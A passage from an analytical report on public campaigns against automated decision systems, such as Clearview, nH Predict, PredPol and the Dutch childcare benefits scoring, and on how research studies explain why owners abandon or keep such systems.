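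Clearview says that it has no customers or place of business in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said that the company cannot delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. This does make it hard to delete everyone in one country, but the company could stop collecting faces. The argument about jurisdiction also has some merit. In 2023, a tribunal hearing Clearview's appeal against a British fine of more than £7.5 million agreed that the regulator had no power to impose it.

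A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The judges had not ruled by early December. They must decide whether Clearview monitors people in Britain or only sells a tool to others who may do so, and whether working for foreign police places it outside the scope of British law. The campaign group Privacy International, which joined the case on the regulator's side, argues that only governments can claim such protection, not their private suppliers. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview fears an order to delete data could end its business. If so, a fine of this size would not persuade it to comply voluntarily.

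Even companies with European headquarters often delay paying fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million. But those companies have assets in Ireland, so the state can collect once a court confirms the fine.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore looked for people and organisations they can penalise. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could be penalised for using Clearview, and examined whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors take it up, the executives could face arrest when they travel to Europe, which might worry them more than a fine that regulators cannot collect.

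American courts can enforce their orders against Clearview directly. The ACLU sued it under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting face data, and a state judge rejected Clearview's argument that the law did not apply to a New York company. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. The settlement of a separate class action offered people whose photos Clearview had copied a share in the company's future value instead of cash. The federal appeals court in Chicago threw out that deal in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager" (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

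### UnitedHealth says people decide

Private insurers run Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, for many Americans, and they decide how long to pay for nursing home care after a hospital stay. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with records of about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died, and his estate sued in November 2023.

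UnitedHealth replies that the tool only advises, and that staff make the decisions under Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan. The best evidence against this comes from naviHealth's own documents. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to averages, staff could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home earlier. Either way, case managers had a strong reason to follow the predicted length.

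The complaint's most quoted claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, is weaker. It is based on the roughly 90% of appealed denials that were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Suppose the insurer denied further care to 10,000 people. Twenty would appeal, 18 would win, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 decisions. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, although many who don't may be too ill to appeal.

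Reversals are also common across the industry. Potter cites figures showing that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. This suggests that insurers refuse a lot of care they should pay for, but it also means that a high reversal rate alone cannot show that nH Predict is to blame. To measure the tool's effect, independent doctors could review a random sample of unappealed denials and compare them with denials by insurers that do not use the tool.

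In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth over its use of the nH Predict tool, because Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. The question for trial was therefore whether the tool, in effect, made them, which UnitedHealth denies. UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence it had to hand over, but the court refused in September 2025. By September 2026 the plaintiffs had obtained internal information, but no court had decided the question. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

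Federal regulators told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions but must still consider each patient's circumstances. Pi and colleagues overstate this restriction when they write that insurers cannot use AI to deny coverage. An insurer can comply by having a person sign off on each denial, so it matters how free that person is to overrule the algorithm.

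### Why Google left Maven and kept Nimbus

Google's staff have campaigned against two government contracts, with very different results. Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, became public in March 2018. Project Nimbus is a contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government.

| | Project Maven | Project Nimbus |
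|---|---|---|
| Reported value | At least $9 million | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon |
| Staff protest | More than 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned | Hundreds signed letters, and some held sit-ins |
| Google's way out | The contract expired in 2019 | The terms bar it from cutting off service because of a boycott |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the contract |

Google could leave Maven without breaking its contract, and in June 2018 it announced that it would let the contract expire. Soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The contract was small, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers, many of whom might have refused to work for a military supplier. The staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies.

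The Israeli government had prepared for protests against Nimbus, its cloud contract with Google. A finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the terms of the tender ruled out shutting down services under boycott pressure. This clause made leaving much more expensive for Google, but Google could have refused to sign, so the clause is a poor excuse. Google also says the contract is not for military work, a claim outsiders cannot check. It dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024.

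Pi and colleagues conclude that the contract and Google's business interests made the protests ineffective. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the clause's effect. Microsoft is a closer comparison, as its staff had also been protesting against its work for Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and the next month cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry. It kept its other Israeli contracts. Microsoft seems to have acted because there was evidence of a particular use that broke its own terms, after general objections to the customer had failed.

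### Jordan changes the formula

An owner can address a complaint without meeting the campaign's main demand, as happened with Takaful, Jordan's World Bank-supported cash-aid programme. Its algorithm ranked families using signs of wealth such as electricity and water consumption. These are cheap to collect but can mislead, because a poor family in a badly insulated home may use a lot of electricity. Since repairing the algorithm, officials have used its ranking only to decide who receives aid, not how much.

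Suppose 1,000 poor families apply and there is money for 600. Under the old rules, a wrongly ranked family might get too little or nothing. The change helps the families that got too little, but a family that the formula wrongly ranks 601st still gets nothing, which was the more serious complaint. Pi and colleagues count the change as a minor adjustment that leaves a flawed system largely in place.

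Jordan's government can reasonably reply that it must divide a limited budget somehow. Human Rights Watch wanted it to move towards benefits for everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all older people. These would avoid ranking errors, but would cost more or give each family less. To judge the repair, outsiders would want to know how many families below the poverty line the programme turned away before and after it. The government could publish those figures without revealing the formula.

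### When is the owner right?

Pi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the defences they list are correct. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly matched her with a suspect. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work". He was partly right, because officers had put her photo in a line-up without enough other evidence, and the victim picked her. But the software looks for faces that resemble the suspect's, so basing a line-up on its results increases the risk that a witness will choose a lookalike.

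Detroit accepted as much in 2024, when it settled another man's lawsuit by agreeing that officers could no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match followed by a line-up. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Nobody knows how many searches were run, so an error rate can't be calculated from that number. But when officers in different cities make the same mistake with the same kind of tool, individual error doesn't fully explain it.

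Outsiders can test the claim that people make the decisions by asking how often staff depart from the software's output, and what happens to them when they do. By that test, people had much more say in Allegheny County than in Poland's job centres. But agreement alone proves little, since the staff and the software may both be right. Cases where the software was wrong, such as the faulty Allegheny scores that researchers studied, are better evidence. UnitedHealth could similarly support its defence by showing how often its staff approved much longer stays than nH Predict forecast.

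Critics can also misread a tool. Northpointe's numbers were right when it defended COMPAS, and Allegheny County was right to correct the Carnegie Mellon team. Outsiders could check both replies because they had the records. An owner that disputes critics' numbers but will not release better ones is asking the public to trust it.

Secrecy is harder to interpret because outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone whether it is justified. A welfare agency may have good reason to hide the details of a fraud score, but Idaho's supposed trade secret turned out to be a set of unreliable formulas in a spreadsheet. Outsiders can ask instead for results by group, the rate of successful appeals and a review of randomly chosen decisions, none of which would help anyone cheat. An owner who also refuses these requests has a much weaker case for secrecy.

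A system may be dropped even when its owner has a good defence. In 2023 critics attacked New Zealand's health service for using a tool that ordered surgical waiting lists partly by ethnicity, alongside clinical priority, time waited, location and poverty. The tool was meant to reduce long-standing delays for Māori and Pacific patients. A review found it ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 the health service said it would stop using it because clinical need should come first. The tool already took clinical priority into account, but the government had changed in late 2023, and the parties now leading it opposed using ethnicity in this way.

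## What remains after a system is switched off?

When an owner stops using a system, its past decisions usually stand. A rejected applicant stays rejected, and a family that officials marked as suspicious may still have that mark on file. The data and code often also remain, and the vendor can sell them to someone else. A campaign that only demands an end to the system's use can therefore succeed without helping the people the system has already harmed.

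### Past decisions

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system already in use never went back to review its decisions. As far as they could tell, Amazon did not look again at the résumés its software had marked down, and Oregon did not reopen child-welfare cases it had closed while using its score.

England's A-level grades and Idaho's care budgets are exceptions. Both could be corrected because schools had already submitted their own grades and Idaho knew what each person's budget had been. Neither correction could leave anyone worse off, since students received the higher of two grades and Idaho's claimants kept their highest budget since 2011. Without such a rule, a review can cause new harm. If Oregon had reopened its old reports, investigators might have visited families years after a worker had rightly dismissed a call about them.

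England's reversal was unusually complete, but the grading system still had lasting effects. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects of a system that continue after its owner stops using it. These effects may remain in the data people had to produce for the system, in their relationships or in their state of mind.

From July 2021, researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them in Dhaka. Students there also take British A-levels, which cost about $574 per subject. When the pandemic stopped the exams, the British exam boards asked these teachers, like those in England, to give each student a grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. Few of the schools had kept careful records, because students there do most of their studying in the last month or two before the exams. Some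 schools made up for this by setting five to ten years' worth of old exam papers, and many students copied the published answers.

The boards released the calculated grades on 11 August 2020, and students protested. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours, many of them from students who blamed her for grades that the boards had set. On 17 August, Cambridge International, one of the boards, announced that nobody would receive less than the grade their teacher had given them. The grades of all 33 students rose or stayed the same.

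However, the teachers had not regraded anyone. A teacher who thought two students equally good had to rank one above the other, and might have given the lower one a B instead of an A to justify the ranking. That B still counted after the reversal, even though the ranking no longer did. All the teachers said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

The teachers' answer is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers explained their idea of an imprint before asking directly whether the ranking had changed the grades. Nobody compared those grades with ones the teachers might have given without the ranking. Any other substitute for the exams would have relied on the same patchy records. The algorithm's clearest effect is the ranking without ties, which it needed as an input. To remove the ranking's influence, the boards would have had to ask for new grades while universities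 were already filling their places.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has budgeted far more for redress than Australia paid over Robodebt, and the redress is still unfinished after almost six years. The Dutch state pays working parents most of their childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 the tax authority used software that gave applications a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores without learning what had raised the scores. For some years, a low income or the lack of Dutch nationality raised the score. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality data.

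Other families came under suspicion without a high score. When staff suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all its customers, as they did with about 300 families in 2014. So Johnson and colleagues simplify when they write that an algorithm falsely accused the families.

A harsh rule then left parents under suspicion with large debts. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. Suppose a year's childcare cost €11,000, the benefit covered €10,000 and a mother could prove that she had paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. The tax authority would demand the full €10,000 back. Under a proportional rule, she would have owed about €91. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Staff also accused some parents of "intent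 or gross negligence", which kept them from repaying in affordable instalments.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws exposed the practice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government promised each wronged parent €30,000. The government resigned the following month.

A flat sum is quick to calculate but cannot make up for the loss of a house or a career. The scheme therefore also lets parents claim their actual losses, but this part has been very slow. Most of Australia's Robodebt refunds were easier to handle because the government had records of what people had repaid.

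By October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them as victims and made them a first payment, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget was approaching €12 billion, or roughly €270,000 for each recognised parent, although it also pays for administration, local support and payments to children. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was an official who had warned early on about the treatment of parents. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

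In the Netherlands, about 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on their actual losses, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), the Council of State's summary of two rulings. In mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of these claims. It could not tell the judges how long a claim normally takes.

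Four in five parents choose SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where they tell their story and staff work out a sum. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September SGH was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target. Parents can instead enter their losses on a ministry website and may get an offer within a month, a third of the time SGH takes. Most still choose SGH, perhaps because officials disbelieved them for years and they want somebody to listen. If the same share of the 16,000 use it, SGH will need about three and a half years at its September pace. Even at 675 claims a month, it would take 19 months and finish in 2028.

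Dutch judges can normally order a public body to pay a penalty for each day a decision is late. On 2 December 2026 the Council of State confirmed that the benefits office is exempt from such penalties for late decisions on these claims until 3 June 2027. It reasoned that penalties would certainly not speed up the work and might slow it down. A lower court had set its own deadlines and penalties, arguing that parents would otherwise lack effective legal protection. The Council of State agreed that this was a problem, so it made the exemption temporary.

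The scheme's rules are also still changing. In October the government proposed a law to clarify the steps and deadlines and give parents living abroad the same terms for wider support (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). If other children can rely on that ruling, the cost will rise again.

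### Who pays, and for what?

Most owners in the 40 cases paid nothing to the people they had harmed. Johnson and colleagues found none that paid for non-financial harm, such as distress, humiliation or damaged relationships, but they seem to have overlooked the Dutch scheme, which adds €500 for distress for each half-year that a case lasted. A Seoul court has since ordered small payments in the Lee-Luda case, though the company appealed.

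Harms like these are hard to value in money, and often nobody can say who suffered them. A city that wanted to compensate people whom police stopped in PredPol's boxes, for example, would not know whom to pay. Upol Ehsan, who researched the imprint at Georgia Tech, told the university that reparations should be considered whenever an algorithm harms a group. Owners could make compensation easier by recording which decisions the software influenced.

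Vendors pay even less often than owners. People who lose benefits usually sue under rules that bind only the state, such as due process, and they have no contract with the company that sold the software. Johnson and colleagues cite an Arkansas settlement that the state paid without any contribution from interRAI, the formula's developer, though the settlement concerned the system that replaced interRAI's formula. A public body could sign a contract that requires the vendor to cover such claims, but the vendor would probably charge more. In hiring, the Workday case may offer another way to make vendors pay, since the judge has accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent.

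### PredPol under other names

A vendor that loses one customer can also keep selling to others. After Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, records requests showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which the public had not known about. The company also rebranded, replacing its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing" and taking the name Geolitica. It announced the new name in March 2021, 11 months after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, although Johnson and colleagues put the gap at one month.

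In 2023 SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its intellectual property. Geolitica closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking already sold a product called ResourceRouter, which it had bought in 2018 under the name HunchLab. Like PredPol, ResourceRouter uses past crime and other data to suggest where officers should patrol, and SoundThinking hoped that Geolitica's customers would move to it. Johnson and colleagues write that SoundThinking still maintains versions of PredPol's algorithms.

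There is no public count of the departments that made that move. Some seem to have lost interest in forecasts altogether. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, told The Markup that they had hardly used the software before dropping it. The Los Angeles police later turned to Flock's licence-plate cameras, which do not forecast crime, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had to start a new campaign.

### How often do systems come back?

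Chappidi and Singh came across systems that had been switched off and later brought back, though they were not studying such returns. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents for systems that owners had ended or suspended and found 143 possible cases. On closer reading, they excluded 52, some because they did not involve an AI system and others because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back. They did not count the returns separately, so we know only that these made up less than 36% of the 143. The true share could be higher, since the entries rely on public reports and a quiet return may get no press coverage.

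The examples Johnson and colleagues give are quite different from one another. Uber paused its self-driving car tests during an investigation after one of the cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It had never promised to give up the cars, and it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. Malta stopped its "Safe City" video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The appointment shows renewed government interest, but not that cameras were running. HireVue removed only the analysis of faces from its interview software. Malta's programme is the closest of the three to what Johnson and colleagues call reincarnation.

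### Terms that make a return harder

Nobody has compared shutdowns with and without safeguards against the system's return, so the case for each safeguard rests on how particular systems came back.

An owner that keeps its data and models can easily restart a system, which is why the order against Rite Aid required the company to delete both. Deleting the data alone is not enough. In 2021 Facebook said it would stop recognising faces in users' photos and delete more than a billion face templates, but it kept the underlying model, which Ehsan and colleagues give as an example of an imprint. In October 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it was testing face recognition again, to catch adverts that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people regain their accounts. Those uses may well be worthwhile, but people who had welcomed the deletion had no say in them.

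Deleting records too early can also destroy evidence that victims need. Some Dutch parents suspect that the benefits office wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and the office has refused them payments. In November 2026 the Council of State ordered the office to disclose more information in these cases (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). A shutdown agreement could transfer such records to an independent archive, cut off the owner's access and set a date for deleting them after all claims have closed.

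Bans should describe what the software does rather than name a product, because vendors can rename their products, as PredPol did. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try PredPol, banned predictive policing software from any vendor unless the council approves an exception. Such broad bans can catch harmless products. San Francisco's, for example, covered its staff's iPhones. Such bans also leave vendors free to sell elsewhere. All the bans that Johnson and colleagues found in their cases prohibited using a technology but not developing it.

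An agency that still has the same job to do will look for another tool, so a shutdown also needs a funded replacement. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a chatbot far more easily than a system that other work depended on. After the Arkansas ruling, officials hurried to find a new way of allotting care, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for a fallback before they start using a system. Campaigners have reason to press for this early, since Arkansas chose another algorithm and Idaho, which has no replacement, still runs the old one.

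Finally, somebody has to check that the owner keeps its word. The court in the Pasco County case can enforce the sheriff's promise, but most abandonments are voluntary and no judge oversees them. An owner could agree to publish a yearly list of the products it uses for the same task, including free trials. Chappidi and Singh advise organisations to write down their conditions for revisiting an abandoned system. Campaigners may dislike this because it treats the shutdown as temporary, but many of the practitioners they surveyed expected their organisations to try again, for example once they had more staff or time. If the conditions include a public hearing and an outside test on local data, the owner will at least have to answer the old objections before it starts again.

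## What decides the outcome, and how strong is the evidence?

Arkansas gave up its home-care formula after a court order, England withdrew its A-level grades after four days of protest, and the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol to save money, according to their chief. Several research teams have tried to find out which of these pressures matters most by collecting dozens of cases and looking for patterns. Their studies describe well what happened, but they are weak evidence about why.

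### Why agencies cancelled 61 systems

Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents until September 2020, and found 61 cases. Agencies had put the system into use in 31 cases, had reached a pilot in nine and were developing it in three. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on face recognition.

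For each system, the team listed the factors that seemed to have influenced the decision. Most systems had more than one, so the counts add up to 147.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency or politicians doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
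| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, well ahead of the government's own worries about fairness. But the team included only systems that had been stopped, so the table can't show whether these factors were less common among systems that survived. Civil-society groups have also opposed France's fraud score and Allegheny County's child-welfare score, and both are still in use.

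Redden and colleagues also wrote 12 longer case studies, four each on child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people. The researchers acknowledge that they often could not tell from their brief reviews of the 61 systems whether media coverage had influenced a decision, and that the longer studies were better suited to finding out.

### Comparing campaigns that won and lost

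Johnson and colleagues included failures. In 24 of their 40 campaigns at least one owner abandoned the system, and in the other 16 it stayed in use. They chose cases from a range of fields that had enough public material for a timeline, and stopped adding more when new cases no longer produced new themes. They then compared systems that owners had dropped within days with those that had taken months or years, and arrived at seven factors:

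- Whether people use the system themselves. Owners gave up consumer products faster than systems that officials apply to people who may not know about them.
- What the owner hopes to gain. A stated aim, such as cutting Medicaid spending or raising rents, gives critics something to argue against.
- How much other work depends on the system.
- Whether the owner told the public about it early.
- Whether outsiders can test it.
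- How visible the criticism is.
- Whether lawmakers are willing to act, and whom the law holds liable.

The evidence for some of these factors is thin. The argument for early notice is that some owners who published their plans dropped the system before it could do harm. Missouri's home-care formula is given as an example, but Missouri dropped only its first draft and now relies on a revised formula.

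Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. The set extends beyond shutdown campaigns and includes a lawsuit by authors against the AI company Anthropic over pirated books and a fight against a data centre in a Missouri town. By their coding, 16 of the 43 ended in abandonment, seven of them in the year the dispute began. They identified five factors: how clearly critics can trace the harm to somebody, how broad and visible the coalition is, how much the owner would lose by giving way, whether anyone can enforce a decision, and how critics frame the problem.

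They argue that these factors work together. A large coalition can't make up for the lack of a court with power over the owner, and clear proof of harm may achieve little if the owner has no workable alternative. The factors also matter at different times. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' framing mattered most until the settlement, and after that a court's power to enforce the settlement mattered most.

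Their evidence for this comes mostly from contrasting cases. Stanford's vaccine formula, England's A-level grades and the chatbots Tessa and Lee-Luda were withdrawn quickly. Campaigns against face recognition in São Paulo's metro and Google's Nimbus contract stalled despite having publicity and allies, as did a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. The harms in the stalled cases lay mostly in the future, and the demands threatened something the owner valued highly.

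The published table of cases allows a rough check on the claim about coalitions. The system was abandoned in 15 of the 37 disputes that involved two or more kinds of challenger, such as affected individuals and a union, and in one of the six that involved only one kind. This fits the claim, but six is a very small number, and in at least one of those disputes the challenger, an Air Canada passenger, wanted a refund rather than a shutdown. The table does not score each dispute on the five factors, so readers can't test the other four in the same way.

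### Why a database and a survey gave different answers

Chappidi and Singh got quite different results from two sources. They took 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and collected 17 more cases by surveying people who work on AI projects, 28 of whom gave usable answers. The database figures differ slightly between the paper's text and its summary table, so both appear here.

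| Reason | Database, 91 cases (text) | Database, 91 cases (summary table) | Survey, 17 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected, staff or others | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 3 | 10 | 9 |
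| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The largest discrepancy is in organisational reasons, but the main contrast holds in both versions. Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the database cases and 18% of the survey cases. Problems in development appear in about a quarter of the database cases and 82% of the survey cases.

Both findings may be accurate. The database exists to record harms and controversies, so ethical concerns were almost bound to come first. Also, 77 of its 91 systems ended after release, compared with only one of the abandoned systems in the survey. A model still in development has had little chance to harm anyone or attract a protest, but its developers know about its bad data.

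The survey also has limits. Its respondents volunteered through professional networks and described projects they had worked on. Only 12 of the 17 cases were abandonments. In the other five, the organisation had continued the system against the respondent's judgement.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and looked closely at the 48 to which the database's editors had attached a public response, whether or not the system was shut down. The editors had meant to collect official statements from the organisations responsible, but only five of the 163 reports they tagged as responses were official statements. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians or campaigners had said or done, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist.

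The study is still useful because it compares incidents that drew a response with those that did not. One organisation had both built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. These figures seem to contradict the view of Pi and colleagues that critics do better when they can trace a harm to somebody. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the tags mostly measured how much other people reacted, which is different from whether an owner made a concession.

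### Protest, alternatives and the law

Across the studies, owners usually have several reasons for shutting a system down, and their decision depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. The findings differ more on which pressures influence them.

Redden and colleagues found that doubts about performance were a more common reason for ending systems than protest, while Johnson and colleagues give publicity and outside criticism a larger role. Part of this difference comes from how studies define abandonment. Johnson and colleagues leave out projects that ended for lack of money, whereas Chappidi and Singh count a decision to stop for any reason.

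Protest and poor performance also aren't really competing explanations for a shutdown. Both were involved in the end of the LASER programme in Los Angeles. A researcher could fairly list protest, official review and ineffectiveness as causes of that decision, but the list wouldn't show that the review happened because campaigners had asked for it.

Johnson and colleagues call media coverage a frequent turning point. Pi and colleagues think an owner's financial calculations can matter as much as a campaign's visibility, or more. Robodebt supports this view, because it survived years of bad publicity while the government had no cheap replacement. But Chicago switched off ShotSpotter without a cheap replacement. An alternative probably matters most when the owner can't do without the service. Australia still had to check benefit payments, whereas Chicago's police could answer 911 calls without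 ShotSpotter.

The disagreement about law comes partly from what is counted as legal action. Redden and colleagues list legal action in nearly a third of cancellations, but nine of those 19 cases were city councils passing bans. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them had succeeded when the study was written. Johnson and colleagues found that ending a system through courts or regulators took much longer, often years, and that new bans were faster than lawsuits under existing laws.

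Those speeds are hard to compare fairly. Owners who give way after a week of bad press never reach a judgment, so the court cases involve the most stubborn owners. That these cases take longer doesn't mean that going to court delays a shutdown. The comparison also favours bans, because councils often passed them where few officials yet depended on the technology.

Pi and colleagues make a better comparison, between two disputes in which the harm was well documented and the critics were organised. Writers who sued Anthropic won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion and the destruction of the pirated files, while Clearview has paid none of its European fines. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an American court had power over Anthropic. That is plausible, but the two companies also differ in other ways, including how much money they had.

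### How publicity can look like a cause

All these studies rely heavily on cases that reached the news or a public database. This can make publicity seem to influence outcomes even if it has no effect.

Suppose critics object to 1,000 systems and newspapers cover 200 of the disputes. Owners drop 30% of the systems whether or not newspapers cover the dispute, which means 60 of the publicised systems and 240 of the others. If a database records every publicised dispute but only one in 20 of the rest, it will contain 40 unpublicised disputes, 12 of which ended in abandonment.

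Only 60 of the 300 abandoned systems, or 20%, had press coverage. This database includes just 72 of the abandoned systems, and 60 of those, or 83%, had coverage. A researcher who relied on it could mistake that higher share for evidence that coverage helps to bring systems down.

The mistake becomes clear from the systems that stayed in use. The database has 168 of them, and 140, again 83%, had press coverage. Redden and colleagues could not make this check because they collected only cancelled systems, and Chappidi and Singh could not make it with their database cases either.

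Including systems that survived doesn't always solve the problem. Some owners drop a system without telling anyone, as Chicago's police did with the Strategic Subject List. Suppose that, among unpublicised disputes, the system survived in 560 and its owner dropped it in 240. If the database records one in 20 of the first group but only one in 60 of the second, it will include 28 survivals and 4 withdrawals from these disputes.

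| | Publicised disputes | Other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned in reality | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Abandoned in the database, if it records both outcomes equally well | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Abandoned in the database, if it misses more of the quiet endings | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |

In the last row, publicity seems to more than double a campaign's chance of success. The bias could also run the other way. If shutdowns are more newsworthy than continued use, the database will miss more of the systems that stayed in use, and campaigns without publicity will look more successful than they were.

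Nobody knows which of these patterns the real databases follow. Richards and colleagues warn that their database contains almost only English-language reports, and that a few prolific contributors supplied many of them. One contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident therefore isn't a good measure of how much attention it received.

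The withdrawal of a well-known system is news, so some of the coverage researchers find may be a result of the decision rather than a cause of it. Johnson and colleagues used likes and reposts as a rough measure of visibility and report that prominent cases were more likely to get a prompt response, but give no figures for the difference.

### What owners say, and what counts as one case

Owners' public statements are an unreliable guide to why they shut systems down. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some owners acted under pressure from shareholders or because of financial forecasts that never became public. Owners that do explain themselves may choose the least embarrassing reason. Chappidi and Singh point out that when Stanford researchers took down a demonstration of their language model Alpaca, which had been criticized for producing misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned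 the cost of running it. Both the criticism and the cost could have played a part, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

The totals also depend on what the researchers counted as one case. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol once, as abandoned, because at least one of its many customers gave it up. Under that rule, a product used by 50 police forces counts as abandoned even if only ten drop it. So 24 out of 40 is not a campaign's chance of success. Redden and colleagues often count by place instead, which gives a lot of weight to face recognition, which accounts for 17 of their 61 cases.

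Researchers also have to decide what counts as an ending. Pi and colleagues code Idaho's budget formula as abandoned, though the state still runs it, and Missouri's as repaired. Three of them worked on the coding and disagreed about 12 of the 43 cases, mostly because the second reader had found sources the first had missed. The coding was careful, but these disagreements suggest that an extra hour of searching can change the recorded facts of a case.

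The studies are also not independent of one another. Pi and colleagues drew many of their candidate cases from the 40 in Johnson and colleagues and the 48 in Richards and colleagues, and at least nine of their final cases cite Johnson and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues searched both of the incident databases that the other teams used. Two of these studies may reach the same finding because they cover the same few famous disputes.

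Forty cases would be too few to answer the researchers' questions, even if the records were perfect. Pi and colleagues argue that factors matter mainly in combination, but five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and seven in 128, so most combinations would have one case or none.

### What a better study would do

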